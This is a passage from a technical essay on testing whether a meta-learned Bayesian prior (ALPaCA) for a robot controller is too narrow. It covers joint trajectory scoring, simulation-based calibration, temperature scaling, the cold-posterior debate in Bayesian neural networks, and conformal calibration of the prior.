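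Correlations in a learned prior can make the model overconfident about weights that the recordings don't inform, which is a problem for a safety check. Suppose the prior gives two weights a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9, and the recordings determine the first weight exactly but never excite the second. The model's standard deviation for the second weight still falls from 1 to 0.44, solely because of the correlation in the prior. If the true correlation is zero, the new 95 percent interval contains the true value of that weight for only 47 percent of systems, and no score on those recordings would reveal the error.

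Giacomini and colleagues respond by considering a neighbourhood of priors and choosing the decision with the best worst-case result across them. The researcher uses outside knowledge to set the neighbourhood's size. A robotics engineer can similarly use, for example, the cargo's dimensions to limit how far its centre of mass can be from the robot's.

### When predictive coverage is enough

Good predictive coverage is enough if decisions use only single predictions at inputs like those in the validation set. SaMBO comes close to this case, because it decides whether to try a setting from one interval for one outcome. With the prior fitted to 100 systems, such an optimiser would have nearly the right coverage at a typical input, and the ellipsoid's poor coverage would matter little. But the optimiser chooses its own inputs, and a wrongly narrow interval makes an unsafe setting look safe, so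 coverage may be worse at the inputs it tries than at a typical one.

The controller of Lew and colleagues instead draws up to 2,500 samples of the weights and noise from the permitted sets and simulates the planned trajectory for each. It accepts a plan only if the convex hull of the simulated states avoids the obstacles at every step. The weights in each sample stay fixed throughout the trajectory, just as a real payload stays the same, so an error in the weights pushes the robot the same way at every step.

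A model can be perfectly calibrated for single steps and still misjudge the uncertainty in their total. Suppose each step changes the robot's velocity by an unknown weight, which is the same at every step, plus independent noise, and both have a variance of 0.5. The learned model assigns a variance of 0.1 to the weight and 0.9 to the noise, so its intervals for the first step have the correct coverage at every level. Over ten steps, the total change has a variance of 100 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 55, but the model predicts 100 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 19. Its 95 percent interval contains the true total for only 75 percent of systems.

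Replaying the recording step by step can be even more confusing. By the tenth step, the model has learned enough from the first nine that its average squared error is only 0.67 times the predicted variance. A tester who saw only this figure would conclude that the model is too cautious and might narrow the prior further.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same problem with a coin. One forecaster thinks each toss independently has a two-thirds chance of heads. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails. They agree about any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049 and the second gives it 1 in 3. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves a more extreme result by constructing a decision problem in which a model with the best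 possible score on single predictions chooses no better than at random.

In practice, the 95 percent ellipsoid has some margin, because it allows errors of up to √46.19 = 6.8 predicted standard deviations in any combination of weights fixed in advance. With the prior fitted to 100 systems, errors in a fixed combination would almost never be that large, even though the ellipsoid misses half of all systems. But for each system it misses, some combination of weights does have an error that large, and a planner that searches through thousands of trajectories may find one that depends on it. The safety theorem requires the whole weight vector to be inside the set, which bounds the error in every combination.

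### Scoring whole trajectories

Scoring all of a system's outcomes jointly recovers much of what single predictions miss. Under ALPaCA's prior, the outcomes G of a whole recording are jointly normal, with mean Φθ̄₀ and covariance

σ²(I + ΦΛ₀⁻¹Φᵀ).

The off-diagonal entries describe how strongly the errors at different steps should vary together. The tester doesn't need to build this matrix, because the joint log density is the sum of the step-by-step log densities from the replay. They can compare this sum for each system under different priors.

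The gain from joint scoring can be large. In the example with noise variance 100, suppose the tester records 100 outcomes from each system. If they score each outcome separately under the prior, the correct prior beats the narrow one by an average of 0.02 per system. If they score the outcomes jointly, it wins by 0.29. The normalised squared error of the whole recording is much less useful here because it combines one informative direction with 99 that contain only noise, so the tester would need about 360 systems to detect the fault at two standard errors.

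Wen and colleagues show that, as the number of jointly scored outcomes grows, the divergence between the correct and learned predictions approaches the divergence between the correct and learned beliefs about the system itself. The result requires inputs that cover the whole domain, so it doesn't help with directions that the data never excite. They also prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1, someone who uses the learned predictions to choose the action with the highest expected reward loses at most √(2D), where D is the joint divergence. This guarantee is hard to use for safety. If the reward is 1 for a safe mission and 0 otherwise, keeping the loss below 0.01 requires D below 0.00005, which is too small to measure with a few dozen robots.

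The choice of test inputs also matters. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) compares the true prior for a logistic regression with a model that predicts 50 percent everywhere. When the input had five or more dimensions, even scoring 10,000 random inputs jointly didn't separate the two scores by a factor of two, because random inputs were rarely similar enough for one outcome to be informative about another. When all the test inputs were instead drawn from a single pair of random inputs, ten predictions were enough. Repeating just one input doesn't work, because a model that wrongly treats all inputs as alike would pass.

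On real datasets, Osband and colleagues found that tuned methods made single predictions of similar quality but differed considerably in their joint predictions. ALPaCA is a Gaussian process, so its means and the covariances between pairs of inputs fully determine its joint predictions, which makes pairs a natural choice for testing them. A robot's trajectory already contains many similar states, and a tester can add manoeuvres that return to earlier ones. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, 2020) proposes directly measuring how well a model's predicted correlations between inputs agree with the true ones. This requires a reference for the true values, which a simulator can provide.

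### Repeating measurements and choosing inputs

The tester can reduce the noise by measuring each system repeatedly and averaging the results. In the noisiest example, averaging 100 measurements per system cuts the noise variance from 100 to 1. Detecting the fault then takes about ten systems, or 1,000 measurements in total, instead of 9,300 systems measured once each. Averaging only makes an error of this size easier to detect, and a strict test of the miss rate still needs at least 59 systems.

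The free-flyer can't return to exactly the same state, and near repeats are less informative. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, bound the uncertainty that remains at an input after N measurements within a distance ρ of it. For kernels k that decrease with distance, and noise variance σ², the bound is

k(0) − k(ρ)²/(k(0) + σ²/N).

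If k(0) = 1 and k(ρ) = 0.9, this never falls below 0.19, however many measurements the tester takes. ALPaCA can combine measurements from quite different states because its features specify how they are related, but this relies on the features being right.

The tester can also check before looking at any outcomes whether a recording excites every direction. The eigenvalues of

Λ₀^(−1/2) ΦᵀΦ Λ₀^(−1/2)

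are the ratios r for 32 separate directions in weight space. If one of them is well below 1, the recording cannot test the prior's width in that direction, and the tester should add manoeuvres that excite it.

The size of the manoeuvres matters as well as their variety. The free-flyer may turn at up to 0.25 radians per second, and part of its unknown dynamics depends on the square of this speed. If it turns at a tenth of the limit during a recording, it excites that term only a hundredth as much, which reduces the term's r by a factor of 10,000.

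Lew and colleagues add a second penalty to meta-training that pushes the columns of the network's weight matrices towards being orthogonal. They expect this to give richer features and better estimates of the last-layer weights. The penalty may reduce the number of nearly redundant features, but it can't make the robot visit the states that would excite those features.

Some parameter directions may be impossible to excite. The free-flyer's 32 features approximate only four functions, so some combinations of features may be almost zero at every permitted state and control. An error in the prior's width along those directions is harmless, because it barely affects any permitted trajectory.

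### Recovering the weights in a simulator

In a simulator, the tester can check the ellipsoid itself. They draw a payload from the stated population, turn off the noise and evaluate the unknown dynamics g at many states and controls spread over the permitted range. For each state dimension, least squares gives

θ̂ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀg.

If the fit leaves noticeable errors, the features can't reproduce that system and the capacity assumption fails. Otherwise, the tester computes

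(θ̂ − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ̂ − θ̄₀)/σ²

and records a miss if it exceeds 54.3 in any of the six dimensions. The 59-system test would do here, but since simulated payloads cost little, the tester might as well use several thousand and measure the miss rate accurately.

When features are redundant, so that some combination of them is zero everywhere, infinitely many weight vectors reproduce the system. Ordinary least squares may then return one far outside the ellipsoid, or none at all if ΦᵀΦ is singular. The theorem needs only one suitable vector inside the ellipsoid, so the tester should look for the vector closest to the prior mean, in the distance defined by Λ₀, among those that fit the dynamics to within a small tolerance.

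If the simulator can't turn off its noise, the errors in θ̂ add Σ 1/rᵢ to the squared distance on average. With all 32 ratios equal to 10, this adds 3.2, which could make a few good systems look like misses. Using ALPaCA's own updated mean instead of θ̂ would be much worse, because the update pulls the estimate towards the prior mean. With a ratio of 1 in every direction, this pull halves the distance on average and would hide many real misses.

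### Why simulation-based calibration doesn't test the prior

Simulation-based calibration is a standard method that closely resembles this check, but it tests whether an inference algorithm is correct. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the form described here. The tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the inference algorithm and finds the rank of the original parameter among draws from the posterior, then repeats this many times. If the algorithm is correct, every rank is equally likely, because the original parameter is also a random draw from the posterior given the simulated data.

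The method assumes the prior is correct. In the noise example, it would draw weights from the learned prior, with variance 1, and ALPaCA would pass even though the real weights have variance 4. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, state that the method can't reveal a discrepancy between the model and the process that generated the real data.

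Simulation-based calibration is still a good way to find coding mistakes if the tester ranks the right quantities. Modrák and colleagues point out that ranking only the parameters can't detect an algorithm that ignores the data and returns the prior. They recommend also ranking the joint likelihood of the data, which does detect it. Ranking each parameter separately can also miss errors in how parameters vary together. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports uniform ranks for individual parameters over 999 simulations and leaves a test of their joint distribution to future work. A tester would want that joint test because the safety theorem relies on an ellipsoid.

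*Posterior SBC* (2025), by Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, describes a variant that starts from real data. The method computes the posterior given the observed data and draws a parameter from it. It then simulates new data from that parameter, refits the model to the observed and simulated data together, and ranks the drawn parameter in the new posterior. This concentrates the test on the parameter values that matter for the observed data. In an example with 50 groups of five observations, the algorithm failed only in a small region, so the original method missed the failure even after many simulations, while the new method found it.

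But posterior calibration wouldn't expose a narrow prior either, because the observed data only determine which parameter values are tested, and the simulated data still come from the model. ALPaCA computes its posterior with an exact formula, so if its code is correct, it passes both versions of the calibration test whether or not its prior resembles real systems.

The method becomes a test of the prior when the tester generates data from a different model than the one being fitted, as the algorithm in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) allows. For the free-flyer, the tester can draw payloads from the physical simulator instead of weights from the learned prior, then recover each payload's true weights and rank them in ALPaCA's posterior. In the noisiest example, the 95 percent posterior interval then covers 67 percent of systems after one observation, while the predictive interval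 covers 94.7 percent. This test detects the fault despite the noise because it compares the posterior with the true weights, which the simulator supplies.

Real robots don't supply it, so the tester has to go back to comparing predictions with outcomes. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends simulating data from the prior and checking that they cover the observed data, and it treats a prior that is too narrow as misspecification. One can also simulate from the posterior and compare the results with the same observations, but Säilynoja and colleagues warn that this uses the data twice and can make the model look better than it is. According to *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026), a failed check can't distinguish inaccurate inference from a simulator that can't produce the data. Simulation-based calibration helps here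 because, once it has ruled out errors in ALPaCA's code, the remaining possible causes are the prior, the features and the noise model.

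## Temperature scaling: widening the prior after training

If a tester finds that a learned prior is too narrow, they can try temperature scaling instead of retraining the model. Lew and colleagues suggest this but don't specify which of ALPaCA's distributions the fitted number T should multiply. Depending on the choice, the same held-out data can lead to a correct prior or to a model whose first prediction has the right width but whose later predictions are far too wide.

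### Dividing the logits of a classifier

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made temperature scaling popular as a cure for overconfident classifiers. A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes one score per class, the logit zₖ, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by T before the conversion:

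pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. To fit the temperature, Guo and colleagues freeze the network and maximise the log probability of the correct classes on held-out data. They assume that later data will come from the same distribution.

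On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between a 110-layer network's confidence and its accuracy from 16.5 to 1.3 percent. Guo and colleagues also tried a full linear transformation of the logits, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. It overfitted the 5,000 held-out images and raised the gap to 25.5 percent. When they fitted one factor per class, the factors were nearly equal, so a single number was enough for these networks.

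Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain why T is easy to fit. The held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T, and it has exactly one minimum if the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If the network makes no mistakes, the best-fitting temperature is zero and the model becomes completely certain. This is dangerous when the held-out set is just too small to reveal any mistakes, so they suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or regularising the fit slightly. They trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used the fitted number to test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts.

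### Three operations on a Gaussian model

ALPaCA has no logits, and there are three places to put a temperature in a Gaussian model.

The simplest is the predictive variance. The tester replaces each predicted variance v by Tv and leaves the predicted mean alone. Up to a constant, the average log density of the held-out outcomes is then

−½ log T − (mean of z²)/(2T),

where z is the standardised error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

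T = mean of z²,

so the fitted temperature is just the mean normalised squared error. For the twenty systems whose squared errors averaged exactly 1, this gives T = 1 and changes nothing, although one of them was 3.2 standard deviations from its prediction.

The tester can instead multiply only the prior covariance, by replacing Λ₀ with Λ₀/T before the mission starts. After some data, the predictive variance is

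σ²(1 + φᵀ(Λ₀/T + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ).

To fit T, the tester replays the held-out systems at several candidate temperatures and keeps the one with the highest total log density. There is a closed form if the tester uses only first predictions and the prior contributes r times as much variance as the noise to all of them. With m as the mean of z², it is

T = ((1 + r)m − 1)/r.

As data accumulate, ΦᵀΦ outweighs Λ₀/T, and the temperature stops mattering in every direction that the data excite.

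The third operation raises a distribution to the power 1/T. Raising the likelihood to this power changes the posterior precision to Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ/T, so each observation counts as 1/T of an observation. This has no effect before the first observation, so it can't widen the prior at the start of a mission. Raising the whole posterior to this power multiplies the covariance of the weights by T at every time and leaves their mean unchanged, which is equivalent to widening the prior and discounting the data by the same factor. The tester can again choose T by comparing held-out log densities.

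### Noise variance 1, learned prior variance 1, true prior variance 4

In the earlier one-weight example, the noise variance is 1 and the learned prior gives the weight a variance of 1 instead of the true 4. First outcomes therefore have a variance of 5, but the model predicts a variance of 2, so the mean of z² is 5/2 = 2.5.

The table compares the operations. Each cell gives the variance that the model predicts, followed in brackets by the actual mean squared error.

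| Operation | First prediction | After 10 observations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 (5) | 1.09 (1.12) | 1 (1) |
| Predictive variance × 2.5 | 5 (5) | 2.73 (1.12) | 2.5 (1) |
| Prior covariance × 4 | 5 (5) | 1.10 (1.10) | 1 (1) |
| Posterior to the power 1/4 | 5 (5) | 1.36 (1.12) | 1 (1) |
| Likelihood to the power 1/4 | 2 (5) | 1.29 (1.38) | 1 (1) |

Scaling the predictive variance fixes the first prediction but also inflates the noise variance, which was already correct. Once the data have determined the weight, the error variance is 1, but the model still predicts 2.5. Its nominal 95 percent interval then contains 99.8 percent of outcomes, and more data will not correct this.

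Scaling the prior gives T = (2 × 2.5 − 1)/1 = 4, which recovers the true prior. Every later prediction then has the right width. The predicted means also improve, whereas a classifier's temperature can't improve its accuracy. After one observation, the original model moves its estimate halfway to the outcome, while the corrected one moves it four fifths of the way. This lowers the mean squared error of the next prediction from 2.25 to 1.8.

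Raising the posterior to a power leaves the weights' variance permanently too large, by a factor that approaches 4, though this affects predictions less and less. Discounting the likelihood makes matters worse because it keeps the estimate close to the prior mean, which is wrong when the prior is too narrow.

The easiest way to scale the predictive variance in ALPaCA is to multiply σ², which is a factor of the whole expression. But this also scales the prior covariance. With T = 2.5, the prior and the noise both get a variance of 2.5. Their sum is correct, but the prior's variance should be 4 and the noise's should be 1, so the prior's 95 percent interval contains the true weight for only 88 percent of systems. Intervals for predictions over several steps are also too narrow. The sum of ten outcomes from one system has a variance of 100 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 410, but this model predicts 2.5 × 110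 = 275, so its 95 percent interval contains the sum for 89 percent of systems.

### Fitting the temperature on the right data

The tester has to fit the prior temperature T on the held-out systems reserved for this purpose. Meta-training by maximum likelihood has already chosen the best overall width for the training systems, so fitting T on them would give exactly 1, however badly the prior fits new systems. A penalty on the prior covariance can push the fitted T slightly above 1, but only by the amount that the penalty narrowed the prior.

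The tester's choice of predictions to score also matters, because pooling them hides a prior that is too narrow. When the tester pools the first 100 predictions from each system, the fitted temperature for the predictive variance falls from 2.5 to 1.03, and the 95 percent interval for the first prediction still contains only 79 percent of outcomes. Fitting a prior temperature to the same recordings avoids this problem, because the joint log density of a whole recording is highest, on average, at the true prior.

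The fitted temperature can be very imprecise. With one first prediction from each of 59 systems, the estimate of a prior temperature of 4 has a standard error of about 0.9. Longer recordings help only a little, since even knowing the 59 weights exactly would leave a standard error of about 0.7. If the noise variance is 100 instead of 1, the standard error from first predictions is about 19, which makes the fit useless. About 44 percent of the time, the outcomes then vary less than the noise alone would imply, so the best-fitting temperature is zero, and the tester would give the prior no width even though it is already too narrow for the population. Mattei and Loureiro's rule of forbidding temperatures below 1 makes sense here too, since the prior only has to be conservative.

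### A temperature for 32 weights

With many weights, the temperature that gives the best predictions can be much too small for the credible set to reach its stated coverage. For example, the 95 percent ellipsoid of the earlier prior, which was fitted to 100 training systems with 32 freely varying weights, misses about half of new systems.

Suppose the tester fits T to noise-free single predictions. The standardised error follows √1.01 times a t distribution with 99 degrees of freedom, so its mean square is

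1.01 × 99/97 ≈ 1.03.

To find the temperature that gives the ellipsoid the right coverage, the tester needs the weights themselves, which a simulator can supply. Multiplying the prior covariance by T raises the ellipsoid's threshold from 46.19 to 46.19T. The squared distance of a new system's weights follows 47.05 times an F distribution with 32 and 68 degrees of freedom, whose 95 percent quantile is about 1.61. The required temperature is therefore

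T = 47.05 × 1.61/46.19 ≈ 1.64.

The temperature that maximises the joint density of all 32 weights lies between these two. It equals the mean squared distance divided by the number of weights, 48.5/32 ≈ 1.52. A tester could get close to this value by scoring whole recordings, provided the recordings excite every direction and the noise is small.

| How the tester chooses T | T | Coverage of 95% ellipsoid | Coverage of 95% predictive interval |
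|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature | 1 | 49% | 94.6% |
| Likelihood of single predictions | 1.03 | 53% | 95.0% |
| Joint likelihood of the weights | 1.52 | 91% | 98.2% |
| Coverage of the ellipsoid | 1.64 | 95% | 98.6% |

Fitting the temperature by average likelihood makes the squared errors match the predicted variances on average over the scored inputs and systems. This is useful if the controller depends only on typical predictions. It doesn't guarantee coverage at any particular level, and it gives even less assurance about the credible set.

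A tester who needs a given coverage should choose T so that the prior's ellipsoid contains the required share of systems, or take a suitable quantile over systems, as conformal methods do. Mattei and Loureiro describe a similar approach for classifiers, which chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy instead of maximising the likelihood. At the free-flyer's level of 99.17 percent, the ellipsoid in this example needs a temperature of about 1.7.

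### Directions that one number can't repair

Even at a temperature of 1.64, the prior's standard deviation in its narrowest direction is typically still less than 60 percent of the proper value, and the 95 percent interval there contains the true value for only about three systems in four. The ellipsoid reaches 95 percent coverage because the prior is now too wide in most other directions. Correcting the standard deviation in the narrowest direction would typically take a temperature of almost 5.

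Suppose the prior is correct in 31 directions but has half the proper standard deviation in the last. Squared errors in that direction are then four times as large as predicted, and maximising the joint likelihood gives T = (31 + 4)/32 ≈ 1.09. This raises the coverage of the 95 percent interval in the narrow direction only from 67 to 69 percent. Setting T = 4 would correct that direction, but would also double the standard deviation in the 31 that were already correct. The robot might then have to perform extra manoeuvres to learn what the original prior already described accurately.

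If the prior has zero width in some direction, as it can when there are few training systems, no temperature can widen it there, because any multiple of zero is zero. The tester has to add some variance in that direction instead, which requires outside knowledge or a hyper-prior.

One could fit a separate temperature for each direction without violating the capacity assumption, since the features stay the same. But the fit becomes less reliable as the number of temperatures grows. Guo and colleagues had this problem when they fitted 10,000 parameters to 5,000 images, and a robotics engineer may have only a few dozen held-out systems. Six temperatures, one for each state dimension of the free-flyer, are more realistic than 192.

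### What a wider prior does to the confidence sets

The theorem of Lew and colleagues holds for any prior that satisfies its assumption and stays fixed during the mission, so the tester can simply put Λ₀/T in place of Λ₀. The confidence radius becomes

βₜ = σ [ √( 2 log(1/δᵢ) + log det(I + TΛ₀⁻¹ΦᵀΦ) ) + √( λₘₐₓ(Λ₀) χ²_d(1 − δᵢ) / (T λₘᵢₙ(Λ₀/T + ΦᵀΦ)) ) ].

A higher temperature increases the first term because the prior leaves more uncertainty for the data to remove. It reduces the second term because the prior mean has less influence on the estimate.

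At the start of the mission, with equal prior eigenvalues, the two Ts in the second term cancel and the free-flyer's radius remains 10.5σ. The set still extends √T times as far in every direction, or 28 percent farther for T = 1.64, because distance in the theorem is measured with Λ₀/T. Once the data are ten times as informative as the original prior in every direction, temperature scaling increases the radius only from 11.5σ to 11.8σ and widens the set by about 5 percent.

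If the tester multiplies σ² instead, the set stays 28 percent wider for the whole mission. If they scale only the reported predictive variances, the controller's confidence sets don't change. A tester could therefore report well-calibrated predictions for a robot that still plans with the original narrow prior.

### The cold-posterior debate

A fitted temperature can be a misleading measure of how wrong the prior is, as a long debate about Bayesian neural networks shows. These networks have a posterior over all their weights, not just the last layer.

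Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and found that temperatures far below 1 gave the best predictions on held-out data. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy and log likelihood both improved considerably once T was below 0.1, and the improvement persisted down to T = 0.0001. For a network that classifies film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. A temperature of 0.1 counts every data point ten times, so these "cold" posteriors contradict ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

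If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is accurate, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior. On real data, at least one of the three must therefore be wrong, and researchers have argued about which.

**Approximate inference.** No one can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so a poor approximation might explain the effect. Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampling method with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more exact method, on small networks and found close agreement. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) then applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to the full-sized networks and got good predictions at T = 1. This doesn't show that the earlier sampler was at fault, because the experiments had also turned off data augmentation, the practice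 of training on flipped and cropped copies of each image. Without augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues' own code no longer showed the effect on images either.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, cite another argument against blaming inference. Adlam and colleagues had produced a cold-posterior effect in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, by setting the model's noise variance too high. If the model assumes Gaussian noise with a variance of 4 and the real variance is 1, raising the likelihood to the fourth power gives the likelihood for the correct variance. The best temperature for learning the weights is then 1/4, even if the prior is perfect.

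Data augmentation can make the likelihood wrong, with the same effect as too much noise. According to the review in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024), the usual implementation gives the training images too little weight, and a low temperature compensates for this. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review network used none and still did best at a low temperature.

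**Curated data.** Aitchison proposed that low temperatures are needed because the makers of benchmark datasets discard ambiguous images. If an image enters the dataset only when S people independently give it the same label, the probability of the label is p^S instead of p. The likelihood should then be raised to the power S, which corresponds to T ≈ 1/S. Noci and colleagues found no cold-posterior effect in a real curated dataset, but could produce one by simulating strong enough curation.

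Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their standard normal prior and found that each one assigned nearly all images to the same few classes, so this prior is clearly wrong for photographs. Larger networks also had lower optimal temperatures.

Noci and colleagues tried to separate the last two explanations by training on random subsets of different sizes. The log-likelihood is a sum over all data points, while the log-prior counts only once, so a bad prior does the most harm when there are few data. Curation affects every data point equally, so if it were the cause, the optimal temperature would be the same for any random subset. The effect grew stronger as the subsets shrank, which suggests that the prior contributes. But they could also produce the effect with augmentation alone or simulated curation alone, so they concluded that it has several causes and probably no simple fix.

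Wenzel and colleagues tried normal priors with a range of variances and found that the best temperature was well below 1 for all of them. Marek and colleagues found that the scale of a normal prior had almost no effect on how confident the trained network was. To nearly match a cold posterior at T = 1, they needed a different kind of prior, one that directly favours confident predictions. A best temperature far from 1 may therefore be due to a fault in the prior that no change of width would fix.

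The best temperature also depends on the score. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, approximated the posterior by a normal distribution around a trained network and tested four image datasets. The coldest posterior almost always gave the best accuracy. The temperature with the best log likelihood was below, equal to or above 1 depending on the dataset, even though they had tuned the prior's width and used no augmentation. Accuracy at a fixed temperature also depended on which trained network they started from, even with the same data and likelihood. They conclude that a temperature does more than correct a wrong prior or likelihood.

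*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more optimistic account of what the effect reveals. It shows that a cold-posterior effect implies underfitting, where the ordinary posterior fits the training data less well than it could. Together with earlier results, this implies that the prior or the likelihood is also wrong. The thesis presents changing T as a legitimate way to find a better combination of the two. That may be a good way to improve predictions, but it doesn't identify which of them was wrong.

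In some models, prior width and temperature are the same quantity. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, studied a two-class classifier with random features, a factor β that multiplies the logits, and a prior with precision βλ. Multiplying all the weights by β removes it from the logits and leaves a prior with precision λ/β. The marginal likelihood depends only on this ratio, so data can't determine β and λ separately. Choosing the ratio by marginal likelihood gave well-calibrated predictions in their setting, so this needn't be a problem for someone who only wants predictions.

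### Diagnosing the fault in ALPaCA

ALPaCA computes its posterior exactly, which rules out approximate inference as a cause, but the direction of a fitted temperature can still be confusing. In the one-weight example, the narrow prior needs a temperature of 4. If the tester instead leaves the prior alone and fits a power to the likelihood, scoring the prediction after one observation, the best power is about 3, a temperature of 1/3, because counting the observation three times offsets the narrow prior's pull on the estimate. The best temperature for the whole posterior after that observation is 2.5. All three values result from the same overly narrow prior, so a fitted temperature can't be interpreted without knowing what it multiplies.

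The tester can learn more by computing the mean of z² separately for each number of observations. The next table shows three populations that all give a mean z² of 2.5 on the first prediction when the model assumes prior and noise variances of 1.

| True prior variance | True noise variance | First prediction | After 1 observation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
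| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

If the number falls towards 1, the prior is too narrow and the tester should scale its covariance. If it stays constant, multiplying σ² is exactly right. If it rises, the noise is larger than the model assumes, and widening the prior is the wrong remedy. A failure of the capacity assumption can also make the number rise, because features that can't reproduce a system cause errors that persist however much data the model receives. The tester can distinguish the two causes by repeating the same input, since noise changes between repetitions and the error from inadequate features doesn't.

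### Temperatures that vary with the input

Temperature scaling also applies the same temperature to every input. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier's overconfidence comes mostly from a small share of its predictions. The fitted temperature is usually above 1, so it lowers the confidence of every prediction, including the many that were correct and deserved more confidence.

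Joy and colleagues therefore predict a separate temperature T for each image. A small generative model learns where images of each class usually lie among the network's internal features. A second small network takes the likelihood of the new image under each class and outputs T. Images that harm calibration tend to lie far from the centre of their class, so the likelihoods help show how much to trust the classifier. Joy and colleagues train both parts on held-out images, which usually takes less than a minute, and report better calibration than with a single temperature. They argue that learning T together with the classifier would fail, because a network that gets almost every training image right would learn to be confident everywhere.

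Gaussian processes can have the same problem. Capone and colleagues plot an example in which the nominal 95 percent interval contains less than 80 percent of the data but is much too wide far from the training points. Multiplying the variance by a constant would raise coverage but make the wide parts even wider. Their method refits the kernel for the intervals, which works rather like a temperature that varies with distance from the data.

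For the free-flyer, a tester might want one temperature for gliding and a higher one for spinning. This is straightforward for the predictive variance, but it is risky for the prior. Letting the prior variance of the unknown dynamics grow by a factor T(x, u) is the same as multiplying the features by √T(x, u). Suppose the original features satisfied the capacity assumption, so that θ⋆ᵀφ reproduced a system exactly. With the new features, someone would have to find weights θ′ with

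√T(x, u) · θ′ᵀφ(x, u) = θ⋆ᵀφ(x, u)

for every permitted state and control, and in general no such weights exist. The correction could therefore break the capacity assumption. Scaling chosen directions in weight space doesn't have this drawback.

Fitting more temperatures also creates more chances to fit noise. Suppose the prior is correct and the tester fits a separate predictive temperature for each of ten kinds of motion, using one first prediction per kind from each of 59 systems. Each temperature has a standard error of about 18 percent. If the errors for different motions are independent, the lowest of the ten temperatures will typically be about 0.73, which would make correct intervals for that kind of motion 14 percent narrower. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this but makes some correct intervals slightly too wide.

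Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among all linear transformations of the logits, dividing by a temperature is the only one that never changes a classifier's predicted class, so any more flexible correction that preserves the class must be nonlinear. They cite Berta and colleagues, who show that the best correction is usually nonlinear even in very simple cases, and they consider it an open question why a single temperature works as well as it does.

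## Coverage guarantees that do not assume the learned prior is right

Fitting a temperature by likelihood does not guarantee any particular coverage. Several methods do guarantee coverage and still use the learned prior, so a good prior still gives narrow sets. The guarantee comes from ranking held-out systems, from moments of the true weights, or from physical limits. Each method makes its own assumptions, and most guarantee coverage only for predictions.

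### Ranking the held-out systems

Conformal prediction compares new data with held-out data to turn any model's output into a set with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). To apply it to a learned prior, the tester ranks whole systems.

For each of J held-out systems, the tester finds the smallest temperature at which the prior's credible set contains the system's true weights θ⋆ⱼ. In one state dimension of ALPaCA, this is

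Tⱼ = (θ⋆ⱼ − θ̄₀)ᵀΛ₀(θ⋆ⱼ − θ̄₀) / (σ²χ²_d(1 − δᵢ)).

For the free-flyer, Tⱼ is the largest of the six values. The tester sorts the J temperatures and multiplies the prior covariance by the k-th smallest, T̂, where

k = ⌈(J + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the allowed miss rate. The brackets mean rounding up. If k exceeds J, there are too few systems and no finite temperature will do.

The proof is short. Let T_new be the temperature that the next system would need, so that the widened set covers it exactly when T_new ≤ T̂. Assume the J + 1 systems are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and that no two temperatures are equal. The new system is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to J + 1, and the set covers it if its rank is at most k. Therefore

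P(T_new ≤ T̂) = k/(J + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise this probability. The argument holds even if the prior is not normal or has the wrong width, as long as the prior and features come from other systems.

The earlier prior with 32 weights was fitted to 100 training systems. Setting its temperature using 19 further systems would typically give a value of about 1.7, close to the 1.64 that gives 95 percent coverage.

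### Why 19 systems here and 59 before

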